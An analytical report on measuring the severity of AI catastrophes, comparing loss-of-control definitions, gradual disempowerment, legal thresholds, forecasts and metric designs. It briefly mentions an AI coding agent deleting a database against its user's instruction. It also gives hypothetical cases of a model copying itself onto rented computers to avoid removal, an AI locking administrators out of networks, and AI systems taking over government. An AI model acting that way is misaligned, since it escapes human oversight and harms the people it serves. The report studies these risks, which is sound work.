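The score of 62 separates the first two of the team's three categories. It comes from the 2011 US Strategic National Risk Assessment's $1 billion cut-off for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. Events that score lower are "deviations", such as when an AI coding agent deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. Events between this boundary and an existential catastrophe are "bounded" loss of control, and extinction is "strict" loss of control.

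All 12 scenarios were well above 62. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers use "loss of control" for events much more harmful than any AI incident so far. That is plausible, but the team left out 28 of the 40 scenarios because it couldn't put a price on them. The graph may therefore reflect which disasters are easy to price as much as what researchers fear. The team acknowledges that extinction may be overrepresented because its outcome is unusually clear.

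The $550 trillion price put on extinction is doubtful. It comes to less than $70,000 for each of the more than eight billion people alive, and it includes nothing for the generations who would never be born. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe in the literature and offer their upper boundary only as an illustration.

They also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose power over their future, because its outcome was too uncertain for their method. Wisakanto and colleagues, by contrast, list an AI system that disempowers humanity as an example of their highest severity level.

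Stix and colleagues suggest that future researchers could estimate how much a scenario would harm each person's health or wellbeing. This approach could assign a severity score even to a takeover that caused no deaths or economic losses, though someone would first have to judge how people would fare under it.

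## How can harms that leave most people alive be measured?

Suppose that over 20 years AI systems take over most of the paid work and administration in a country of 50 million people. Nobody dies as a result. Income per person doubles and health improves. Elections still happen, but whichever party wins, the same AI systems write the laws, set the budget and direct the police, and voters cannot change what the systems do.

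In this outcome, 50 million people have lost the power to change who or what governs them. Counts of deaths and property damage don't capture this loss because both are zero, and measures of output or health show an improvement.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and several co-authors, describes this kind of outcome. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. But companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore people for long. If AI can do the work, that need weakens, and so does the pressure to keep people satisfied.

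*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this could happen in each domain. In the economy, people lose both their jobs and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. In politics, a state run by AI works efficiently but leaves citizens no way to take part. Losses in one domain can worsen the others. For example, people without wages pay less tax, which gives the government less reason to listen to them.

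This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to a rival that uses AI instead, so even owners who would prefer to keep people in charge have a reason to replace them.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most direct criticism. People who no longer earn wages can still own companies and land, and AI systems can invest on their behalf. Governments can tax any income that AI systems earn. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people, but doesn't see why everyone would lose them. If developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that universal disempowerment despite solved alignment is ten times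 less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One of the paper's co-authors replied in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that loyal AI advisers might not be enough. If neighbouring states in an arms race all had AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it or might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The co-author was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

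Ownership on paper doesn't guarantee control either. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how the government spends it. This example also supports the critics, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time, rather than through slow drift.

Davidson's objection is a strong argument against the claim that every human would lose influence. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the harm, because most people in the imaginary country would be just as powerless if a few hundred owners controlled the AI systems.

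### Decisive and accumulative risk

Gradual change could also end in a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI system, wipes out humanity or permanently cripples civilisation. An accumulative risk is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

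Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is widespread, and fabricated content has made reasoned public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust obstructs the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

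An assessor who grades one incident at a time could miss damage that builds up across incidents. Suppose a country's hospitals start with a capacity score of 100, and each year a disruption removes 10 points and repairs restore 8. After 20 years the score is 60, and the next disruption lowers it to 50. If hospitals stop coping below 51, that disruption causes a collapse, but the assessor would give it the same grade as the previous 20 because each removed 10 points.

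Some harms accumulate without ever causing a crisis that an assessor could grade. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can build up through repeated use and feedback between AI systems without any single event clearly breaking a rule. A rule that counts only harm from a single incident, such as the one in the US state laws, would exclude this kind of harm.

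The most serious objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite research finding that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh also leaves other researchers to locate the critical thresholds, so an assessor would not know the real equivalent of the 51 in the hospital example.

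Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their hospitals failing or their jobs disappearing can organise, strike and vote. Suppose public anger forces the government to restore 10 points a year once hospital capacity has fallen to 80. Each disruption then lowers capacity to 70, repairs return it to 80, and the collapse does not happen.

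This criticism mainly concerns likelihood. If resistance usually succeeds, permanent disempowerment is less probable, but it would be just as bad if it happened. Jedlička also expects resistance itself to cause harm, because he thinks the spread of AI could provoke major social conflict. An assessor who measured only the slow trend would miss that harm.

### What counts as losing control of AI?

Two influential definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether people must be unable to regain control. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to CSET, this is one of four risks that developers following the Code must always assess. Stix and colleagues point out that the EU definition doesn't imply that the loss is irreversible. The International AI Safety Report's definition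 is narrower because it requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

An AI coding agent deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. The incident fits the broader EU definition of loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the agent. It does not fit the narrower definition because people could still shut the agent down, which gave them a clear path to regaining control. Since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, a developer would also have to consider whether the same kind of failure could cause large-scale harm.

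Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a US Senate bill that defines loss of control even more broadly. Stix and colleagues quote its definition as including an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". The term is similarly broad in aviation, where it can mean only that an aircraft has left its intended flight path.

The narrower definition fits the everyday idea of a catastrophe better, but it is harder to apply during an incident. Suppose a model copies itself onto thousands of rented computers. Engineers may see no way to remove it on the first day, then discover on the tenth that every copy depends on the same payment account, which they can close. The event would have met the definition for nine days and then stopped meeting it, unless assessors decided that a path nobody knew about still counted as clear.

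Both definitions concern control over AI systems, which is different from people's control over their own lives. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains it. They also describe control as a matter of degree that depends on who has it and at what level. For example, the user of the coding agent lost control of a database but not of the company.

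If every AI system in the imaginary country obeyed its operator and shut down on request, neither official definition would apply, even though 50 million people would have lost control of their government. A developer's models could pass every test for loss of control while its customers used them to take power from everyone else.

### Measuring what a society can still do

A functional measure tracks what a system can still do, such as feed people or govern itself, instead of what it contains. Governments already plan for emergencies this way. In 2019, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a list of 55 "national critical functions", activities so important that losing them would severely damage the country's security, economy or public health. They include generating electricity, supplying water, providing medical care, conducting elections and preserving constitutional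 rights. The list identifies what to protect but gives no unit of severity, so an analyst has to choose one for each function.

The UK's National Risk Register grades the impact of each risk on a five-level scale. Its assessors consider human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. They can count deaths, measure economic damage in pounds, and measure a power cut by how many people lose electricity and for how many hours. Public outrage and damage to international relations have no natural unit, so assessors grade them by judgement.

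Even a function with a good unit can be hard to summarise. Electricity regulators often divide the total customer-hours of lost power by the number of customers. Suppose a company has a million customers. The average is one hour per customer whether 100,000 of them lose power for 10 hours or 1,000 lose it for 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks. People in the second group may have to leave their homes.

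The table suggests units for five functions and shows what a good score could hide.

| Function | Possible unit | What a good score could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Customer-hours without power | Every supplier relies on the same AI control system |
| Food | Share of people who can afford enough to eat | One company decides who gets food |
| Payments | Hours of outage multiplied by people affected | The operator can freeze the accounts of its critics |
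| Elections | Share of defeated governments that leave office | Elected officials no longer control policy |
| Courts | Share of rulings against the government that officials obey | People have stopped suing the government |

The first weakness also appeared in the fossil record, where most ways of life survived the end-Permian extinction but few were still shared by more than one species. An assessor can look for it by counting the independent providers of each function. The other weaknesses are harder to fix because they concern who controls a function rather than how well it works. The imaginary country would score well on electricity, food and payments, and a government that lost an election there would still leave office.

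### Measuring who has influence

To measure influence, an assessor has to ask whether people's wishes affect what happens. Chin and colleagues include this in their definition by requiring that the goal is not "a foregone conclusion". Someone who wants the sun to rise gets what they want every day but doesn't control the sun.

Suppose a researcher follows 200 policy proposals, 100 that most voters support and 100 that most voters oppose. At first, the government adopts 60 of the popular proposals and 20 of the unpopular ones. When the researcher repeats the study twenty years later with 200 new proposals, the government adopts 50 from each group. Voters still get half of the proposals they support, but their support no longer makes adoption more likely. The gap between the two adoption rates, a rough measure of voters' influence, has fallen from 40 percentage points to zero.

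This measure can overstate voters' influence. A government may obey business owners who happen to agree with most voters, which would make the voters look influential. AI-written news could also persuade voters to support whatever the government already plans, which would raise the score even though voters had become less independent.

Chin and colleagues describe what people need to have control, which gives an assessor more to check. People must be able to set new goals when circumstances change. They need accurate information, a way to make decisions, a way to act on them, and enough capacity to overcome obstacles. The organisations that act for them must also share their goals. For an electorate, these conditions might mean real choices at the ballot, a free press, the power to dismiss a government, and officials who carry out the new government's policies. A failure in any of these could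 show up before adoption rates change.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a world much like the imaginary country, where a large, prosperous population has no influence. It proposes a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that using the scale requires value judgements.

A single score would also hide how influence was distributed. If 1,000 people kept a score of 1 and the other 50 million fell to 0, the average would be about 0.00002, almost the same as if everyone fell to 0. Yet Davidson expects the first outcome, a concentration of power, and doubts the second, universal disempowerment. An assessor therefore has to report who still has influence as well as the average.

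Researchers have started collecting data on disempowerment at a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs of "situational disempowerment", in which a chatbot risks distorting a user's beliefs or values, or leads the user to act against those values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The paper describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than this, so a low rate in conversations is little evidence of whether citizens can still change their government.

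Teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people working alone even when the teams' work reflects human values less well. If those teams took over most important work, small distortions in each team's work could add up to a large change in society.

### Measuring permanent loss

Losing free elections for five years is a different harm from losing them forever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the scope of a harm from its severity. As Grey and Segerie describe his scheme, scope runs from personal through local, global and "trans-generational" to "pan-generational", which covers almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. An existential catastrophe is crushing and pan-generational.

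The imaginary country is hard to place in this scheme. If the whole world became like it forever, the scope would be pan-generational, but the severity might be only endurable because people would be healthy and rich. Bostrom's written definition of existential risk handles the case better, because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the "potential for desirable future development". People who can never change their government may have lost that potential, even if they live comfortably.

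Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and humanity could eventually recover, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Someone living under AI-enabled surveillance counts as affected, so an event could reach the 10% threshold without killing anyone.

An assessor can estimate how long a harm will last, even though nobody can observe that it is permanent while it is happening. Suppose people have a 5% chance each year of overthrowing one regime and a 0.1% chance of overthrowing another. The first regime will last 20 years on average and the second 1,000, but their chances of surviving the first ten years are 60% and 99%. An assessor who sees an unfamiliar regime last a decade has therefore learned little about which kind it is. Better evidence would be whether citizens can still organise in private, whether soldiers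 could refuse orders, and whether anyone could turn off the AI systems that enforce the regime's decisions.

Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the possible futures that remain open to it. The definition covers extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. Kasirzadeh quotes his view that such a catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". That description fits a takeover better than gradual disempowerment, where historians might never agree on when the decisive moment came.

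Ord does not specify exactly how the available futures determine humanity's potential. In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. The choice matters most when escape is possible but unlikely. In the table, potential is assumed to mean the value of the best future still available, and an ideal future has a value of 100.

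| Event | Futures before | Futures after | Change in potential | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regime takes power that people could overthrow, but probably won't | 50% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 1% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | None | 50 to 1 |
| Humanity loses an ideal future that it was unlikely to reach | 1% chance of 100, otherwise 50 | Certain 50 | 100 to 50 | 50.5 to 50 |

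The regime leaves potential intact but destroys 98% of expected value, while losing the unlikely ideal halves potential and barely changes expected value. Expected value seems the better measure of severity, because a future that people have almost no chance of reaching is little comfort to them. But it requires probabilities for the distant future, and Greaves also asks what kind of probabilities those should be.

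She also asks whether to judge a catastrophe by people's prospects at the time or by what eventually happens. Suppose rebels overthrow the regime, despite having had little chance of success, and humanity reaches its ideal future. The regime's takeover was an existential catastrophe if judged by humanity's prospects at the time, but not if judged by the outcome. Risk assessors need a definition based on prospects because they have to act before they know the outcome.

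People also disagree about whose potential counts. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Kasirzadeh deliberately refers to humanity. If AI systems replaced people and built a flourishing civilisation, Kasirzadeh's definition would count that as a loss of potential, but Bostrom's might not. In a milder version of this disagreement, Davidson argues that a fall in human influence is not always a harm, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent and handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people.

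### Are these measures too subjective?

The main objection to measuring influence or potential is that the results depend on vague concepts and on the assessor's values. A death count also contains value judgements, although it looks more objective. It weights all deaths equally, whatever the victim's age, and excludes anything that happens to survivors.

Suppose one disaster kills 1,000 people who each had five years left to live, and another kills 200 children who each had 70 years left. The first is five times worse when measured by deaths, but the second is nearly three times worse when measured by years of life lost (14,000 versus 5,000). Choosing between these measures is a moral judgment that medical records can't settle. Giving lost political freedom a weight of zero is also a moral judgment, and few people would defend it if it were stated openly.

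This reply answers the objection that only the broader measures depend on values, but not the objection that they are vague. Two investigators with the same hospital records should reach similar death tolls even if they disagree about politics. If they scored a country's influence over its AI systems from 0 to 1, one might choose 0.3 and the other 0.7, and neither could easily show that the other was wrong. A company or government that wanted to avoid blame could exploit that uncertainty.

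The problem is worst for long-term potential, because nobody can observe the futures that an event has ruled out. It is much smaller for narrow questions about functions and control, such as whether a government that lost an election left office, whether officials obeyed a court, or whether an AI system stopped when an operator tried to shut it down in a drill. Investigators with opposing politics could agree on the answers, even if they disagreed about how bad a "no" would be.

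## How much does the metric change the ranking of AI scenarios?

Many definitions of catastrophe pair a number of people with a sum of money. Dividing the sum by the number of people gives an implied exchange rate in dollars per person. California's SB 53, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, implies $20 million per person.

The table compares this rate with the rates implied by other definitions. One definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage.

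| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | 50 deaths | $100 billion | 2 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Roughly 100 million |
| California, SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | 20 million |
| SB 53, earlier draft | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | 10 million |
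| Research cut-off for a global catastrophe | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic level | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | 100,000 |
| Stix and colleagues, human extinction | 8.2 billion deaths | $550 trillion | About 67,000 |

The highest rate is about 30,000 times the lowest, but this doesn't imply an equally large disagreement about the value of a life. When a definition joins two harms with "or", either one is enough to meet it, whether or not the two are equally bad. The definition still treats them alike in practice, because a developer has the same duties under SB 53 whether the risk is 51 deaths or $1.1 billion in damage.

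Because the thresholds are joined by "or", deaths and property damage also don't add up. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $950 million of property would meet neither threshold, while one that killed 51 people and damaged nothing would meet the threshold for deaths.

Some of these rates are per casualty and others are per death. If an attack seriously injures four people for every one it kills, 50 casualties include ten deaths, and SB 53's rate becomes $100 million per death.

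Small drafting changes can greatly alter the implied dollar rate per person. California's legislators doubled it in SB 53 when they halved the number of people and left the dollar amount unchanged.

The last row gives a single price for human extinction rather than a pair of thresholds. Stix and colleagues averaged two estimates and got $543.5 trillion, which they rounded up on their graph. The first estimate, by the American judge Richard Posner, was $600 trillion. It valued each life at $50,000, which implies 12 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. The second counted only the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the reasoning that extinction would destroy all of it.

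High rates also can't be applied to the largest disasters. At $20 million per person, the deaths of everyone alive would count as a loss of $164,000 trillion, more than 300 times the world's wealth. A researcher who wants a money threshold that a disaster could reach therefore needs a lower rate. This doesn't explain why Saeri and colleagues' rate is a tenth of the one in the research cut-off, since their death threshold is also lower.

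### Five invented scenarios

The five scenarios below are illustrations with invented figures. The losses exclude any value placed on lives.

| Scenario | Deaths | Financial loss | Where it happens | How long the disruption lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 million | $3 trillion | Worldwide | 2 years |
| Grid failure | 100,000 | $1 trillion | A country of 25 million people | 6 months |
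| Financial collapse | 2,000 | $8 trillion | Worldwide | 8 years |
| Slow harm | 10,000 a year | $10 billion a year | Worldwide | 20 years |
| Loss of self-government | None | None, and output rises | Worldwide | Permanently |

The slow harm comes from everyday uses of AI, such as bad medical advice. It kills 200,000 people and costs $200 billion in total, but no single incident kills more than five people, so there are at least 40,000 incidents. In the last scenario, AI systems run every government and people can never regain control.

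The next table ranks the scenarios from worst (1) to mildest (5) by five metrics.

| Scenario | Deaths | Dollars | Share of local population killed | Deaths in the largest single incident | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Grid failure | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Financial collapse | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow harm | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Loss of self-government | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

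Four of the five scenarios rank first by at least one metric. The loss of self-government ranks last by four metrics and first by the fifth. No scenario is worse than another by all five metrics, so an assessor can't rank any two of them without deciding which metrics matter.

The grid failure ranks first by share of population because it kills 0.4% of the country's people, while the pandemic kills about 0.06% of the world's. Dividing every death toll by the world's population would give the same ranking as counting deaths, because the divisor never changes. If an assessor counted the share of people affected instead of the share killed, the loss of self-government would move from last place to first or joint first, since it affects everyone.

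The slow harm drops from second place to fourth when only the largest incident counts, because that incident kills five people, while the harm as a whole kills 200,000. The permanence column measures how long the wider disruption lasts, although the deaths themselves are permanent even in a short pandemic.

### Converting deaths into dollars

An assessor could try to avoid choosing between deaths and dollars by converting deaths into dollars. The totals below show how much the result would then depend on the dollar value assigned to each death. They use exchange rates that cover the range implied by existing definitions, though nobody proposed these rates as weights. Each total is the financial loss plus the number of deaths multiplied by the rate, in trillions of dollars.

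| Value placed on each death | Pandemic | Grid failure | Financial collapse | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| $1 million | 8.0 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| $20 million | 103 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| $2 billion | 10,003 | 201 | 12 | 400 |

Among the four scenarios that involve deaths or financial losses, the financial collapse is the worst when each death is valued at $100,000, almost exactly ties with the pandemic at $1 million, and is the mildest at $2 billion. The slow harm becomes worse than the grid failure when a death is valued above $8 million. The loss of self-government scores zero at any value because it involves no deaths or financial losses.

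Real dollar estimates are also much less certain than these invented ones. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of a published scenario in which an AI security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and government networks across the United States. They scaled up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole country, which gave $1.28 trillion based on Hurricane Sandy and $25.4 trillion based on Hurricane Maria, and used the average, $13.3 trillion.

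An engineered pandemic is estimated to cost $14.4 trillion, based on COVID-19, and a long economic disruption $16.7 trillion, based on the first three years of the Great Depression. The security failure is the cheapest of the three at its average estimate, but it would be the most expensive if Hurricane Maria were the right comparison. The choice of hurricane changes its estimated cost by a factor of 20, so the order of these three scenarios by cost means very little.

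### Which thresholds do the scenarios pass?

Whether the invented scenarios count as catastrophic depends partly on their causes. In the pandemic scenario, a model gives terrorists expert-level help in making the virus. In the grid scenario, another model causes the failure by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. In the financial scenario, the collapse begins when many AI trading systems make the same mistake.

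| Threshold | Pandemic | Grid failure | Financial collapse | Slow harm | Loss of self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Forecasting panel's major harm event | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Saeri and colleagues' catastrophic level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not within five years | Yes |
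| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | No | No | No | No | No |
| A tenth of humanity killed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Existential catastrophe | No | No | No | No | Arguably |

The financial collapse kills 40 times as many people as the state laws' threshold, but the laws don't cover it because a trading error isn't a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime, and the systems didn't evade anyone's control. Even if they had evaded control, the $8 trillion might be hard to count toward the laws' money thresholds, because New York's excludes falls in share prices and California's covers only property. The earlier draft of SB 53, as the California State Assembly quotes it, covered damage to "rights in money or property", which would have fitted a financial collapse better.

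The grid failure reaches Saeri and colleagues' catastrophic level only because of its cost. Its 100,000 deaths and the loss of power across one country would each place it one level lower. The pandemic is also more extreme in cost than in deaths, exceeding their money threshold by a factor of 30 and their death threshold by a factor of five.

The slow harm kills twice as many people as the grid failure, but it doesn't clearly pass any of these thresholds. Its deaths are irreversible, as OpenAI's definition normally requires, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether to add up 40,000 unrelated incidents. Over any five years, the harm kills 50,000 people and costs $50 billion. That death toll is one level below catastrophic on Saeri and colleagues' scale, and the $50 billion falls in a gap between two levels. The $200 billion cost over the full 20 years would qualify as catastrophic.

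An event can pass a stricter threshold but fail a looser one. The state laws have the lowest casualty threshold in the table, but they exclude the loss of self-government, which is the only scenario that might be an existential catastrophe, the most demanding category.

### Applying the extinction formula to society

Bush and colleagues' formula for extinctions, C = S × M, splits the change in composition (C) into the average size of the losses (M) and how unevenly they fall (S). An assessor could apply it to social functions by measuring how much of each function's capacity remains after an event. Each loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of capacity before the event to capacity after it, so a loss of 0.25 leaves 78% of capacity and a loss of 1.0 leaves 37%.

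| | Electricity | Food supply | Payments | Courts | M | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even losses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| One large loss | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.43 |

The magnitude is the same in both cases. In the second, electricity is 0.75 above the mean loss and each of the other functions is 0.25 below it:

C = √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4] ≈ 0.43

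An ordinary average of capacity instead ranks the even losses as worse, because they remove 22% of capacity on average, while the single large loss removes 16%. The logarithm gives extra weight to a deep loss in one function, which may be sensible if people can cope with four weakened services more easily than with one that has nearly failed.

C measures how unevenly the four functions change, not how much harm occurs. If all four fell to 1% of their former capacity, C would be zero because they would have fallen equally. If electricity supply grew to 2.72 times its former level while nothing else changed, C would be 0.43, the same as when the supply collapsed.

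S can also be misleading, because a loss of 0.01 in electricity alone gives the same S, 1.73, as a loss of 1.0. Bush and colleagues warn that selectivity becomes unreliable when magnitude is very low, because small errors in a tiny denominator can greatly change the result.

The results also depend on how the assessor divides society into functions. Suppose the assessor splits electricity into generation and transmission, and both have a loss of 1.0. There are now five functions, M rises from 0.25 to 0.40, and C rises from 0.43 to 0.49, although nothing about the disaster has changed. Bush and colleagues found that weighting each animal group equally made little difference to their measure of magnitude, which closely tracked a count of all genera pooled together. Nobody has done a similar check for social functions.

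The formula fails when a function disappears, because M and C become infinite. Bush and colleagues consider such values often misleading for fossils, because a small group can vanish by chance even if its members could have survived. They suggest using finite estimates and leaving out very small groups.

Those remedies don't suit a society that has really lost a function. In the invented scenario where people lose self-government, one function falls to zero while others improve. An assessor could enter 1% instead of zero, which would give a C of about 2.0 if the other three functions stayed the same. Entering 0.1% would give about 3.0, so the assessor's arbitrary choice would determine the result. It would be clearer to report the lost function separately and use the formula only for functions that survive.

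### Why expert forecasts differ so much

Real forecasts also depend on the metric. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median for AI as a whole was 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters, according to Hadshar's write-up with the Forecasting Research Institute. The Delphi figure is about 60 times the AI experts' median and 2,000 times the superforecasters' median.

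The tournament used a much higher threshold: AI had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Saeri and colleagues, who used a threshold of one million deaths, cite this difference as a reason the tournament's probabilities were lower.

The Delphi study's alternative threshold, a $100 billion loss, may matter even more than the number of deaths. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progressed slowly. Five years at the 2026 level would total $125 billion. AI would account for only some of that, but an expert who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud worldwide could plausibly reach the threshold without any deaths.

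The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey provides a better test because it used both a low and a high threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. The probability was therefore 12 to 62 times higher at the lower threshold. The comparison is imperfect because only the second question assumed a particular pace of progress.

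The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the Delphi study and the tournament, because the Delphi experts also seem to have been more pessimistic. Experts in the 2026 survey thought that if a major harm event happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of an event by 2050 gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to just one of 24 categories of risk, even though their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50 and their threshold for money was the same.

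One likely reason is who took part. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated only risks in their own fields, where they may have been especially worried, and some had volunteered for the study. The tournament recruited superforecasters as well as experts, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning. Its AI experts still gave the same event a probability 35 times as high as the superforecasters did, so the choice of forecasters can matter a lot even when the metric is fixed.

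The studies also summarised their answers differently. Saeri and colleagues reported means for the Delphi study, while Hadshar reported medians for the tournament. If nine experts answer 1% and a tenth answers 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. A few very high answers can therefore raise the Delphi figures but would have little effect on the tournament's.

Timing is a weaker explanation. The tournament ended in October 2022, three years before the Delphi study, and AI advanced a great deal in between. But the experts in the 2026 survey gave a 0.08% to 1% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, depending on the pace of progress, and the 2022 experts' estimate of 0.35% is within that range. The later experts had less time left before the deadline, so expert views may have changed more than the estimates did.

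Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. The platform question they cite is about an AI disaster that causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousandth of the one in their Delphi study and its financial threshold is double, so agreement between the two probabilities only weakly supports the Delphi estimates.

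### How the most feared risks change

The threshold can also affect which causes seem most important. For an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters in the 2026 survey most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure. Military AI systems came next, and transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI were named less often. A regulator planning for that event would put a lot of effort into preventing ordinary failures, while one concerned only with the deaths of a tenth of humanity would have less reason to prioritise transport accidents.

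Forecasters can also assess political harm without converting it into deaths or dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which currently classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten would be classified that way by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, five times the probability that experts in the same survey gave to AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. But a country can become democratic again, so the index doesn't measure the permanent loss in the invented scenario.

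Asking experts what worries them most produces yet another order. When Saeri and colleagues' experts each picked up to three top concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th by severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks, but neither was among the top five concerns:

| Top concern | Share of experts who picked it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
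| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality (a shared sense of what is true) | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The two rankings came from different groups of people and different questions. Only the 111 experts who reported relevant expertise could rate the severity of overreliance, whereas everyone could pick it as a concern.

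The question format also affects the ranking. If 100 experts each chose their top three concerns, a risk that all of them ranked fourth would get no votes, even though severity ratings would show moderate worry about it. A risk that 25 experts put first and the other 75 put last would get 25%, nearly enough to top the list.

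## How should a severity threshold be built?

An assessor can build a severity threshold in three ways, each suited to a different decision: convert every harm into one unit, keep separate measures without totaling them, or set several triggers, any one of which is enough to meet the threshold.

| Design | Best case | Main failure | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common unit | Compares very different harms on one scale | Conversion rates can determine the answer, and harms without a rate count as zero | Ranking risks and dividing a safety budget |
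| Profile of measures | Keeps every kind of harm visible | Gives no verdict | Permission to release a model |
| Alternative triggers | Gives a quick answer from partial information | Misses events that fall just short of several triggers | Reporting incidents |

### One unit, a profile or several triggers

Money is one possible common unit. Another is the health-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction. Unlike a death toll, it includes illness and injury.

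Suppose a blackout kills 1,000 people who would each have had 30 more healthy years, a total loss of 30,000 healthy years. Suppose also that an AI companion app makes two million people slightly more anxious for a year. If that anxiety takes 1% off the value of a healthy year, the app's total harm is equivalent to losing 20,000 healthy years, and the blackout is worse. If it takes off 2%, the equivalent loss is 40,000 years, and the app is worse.

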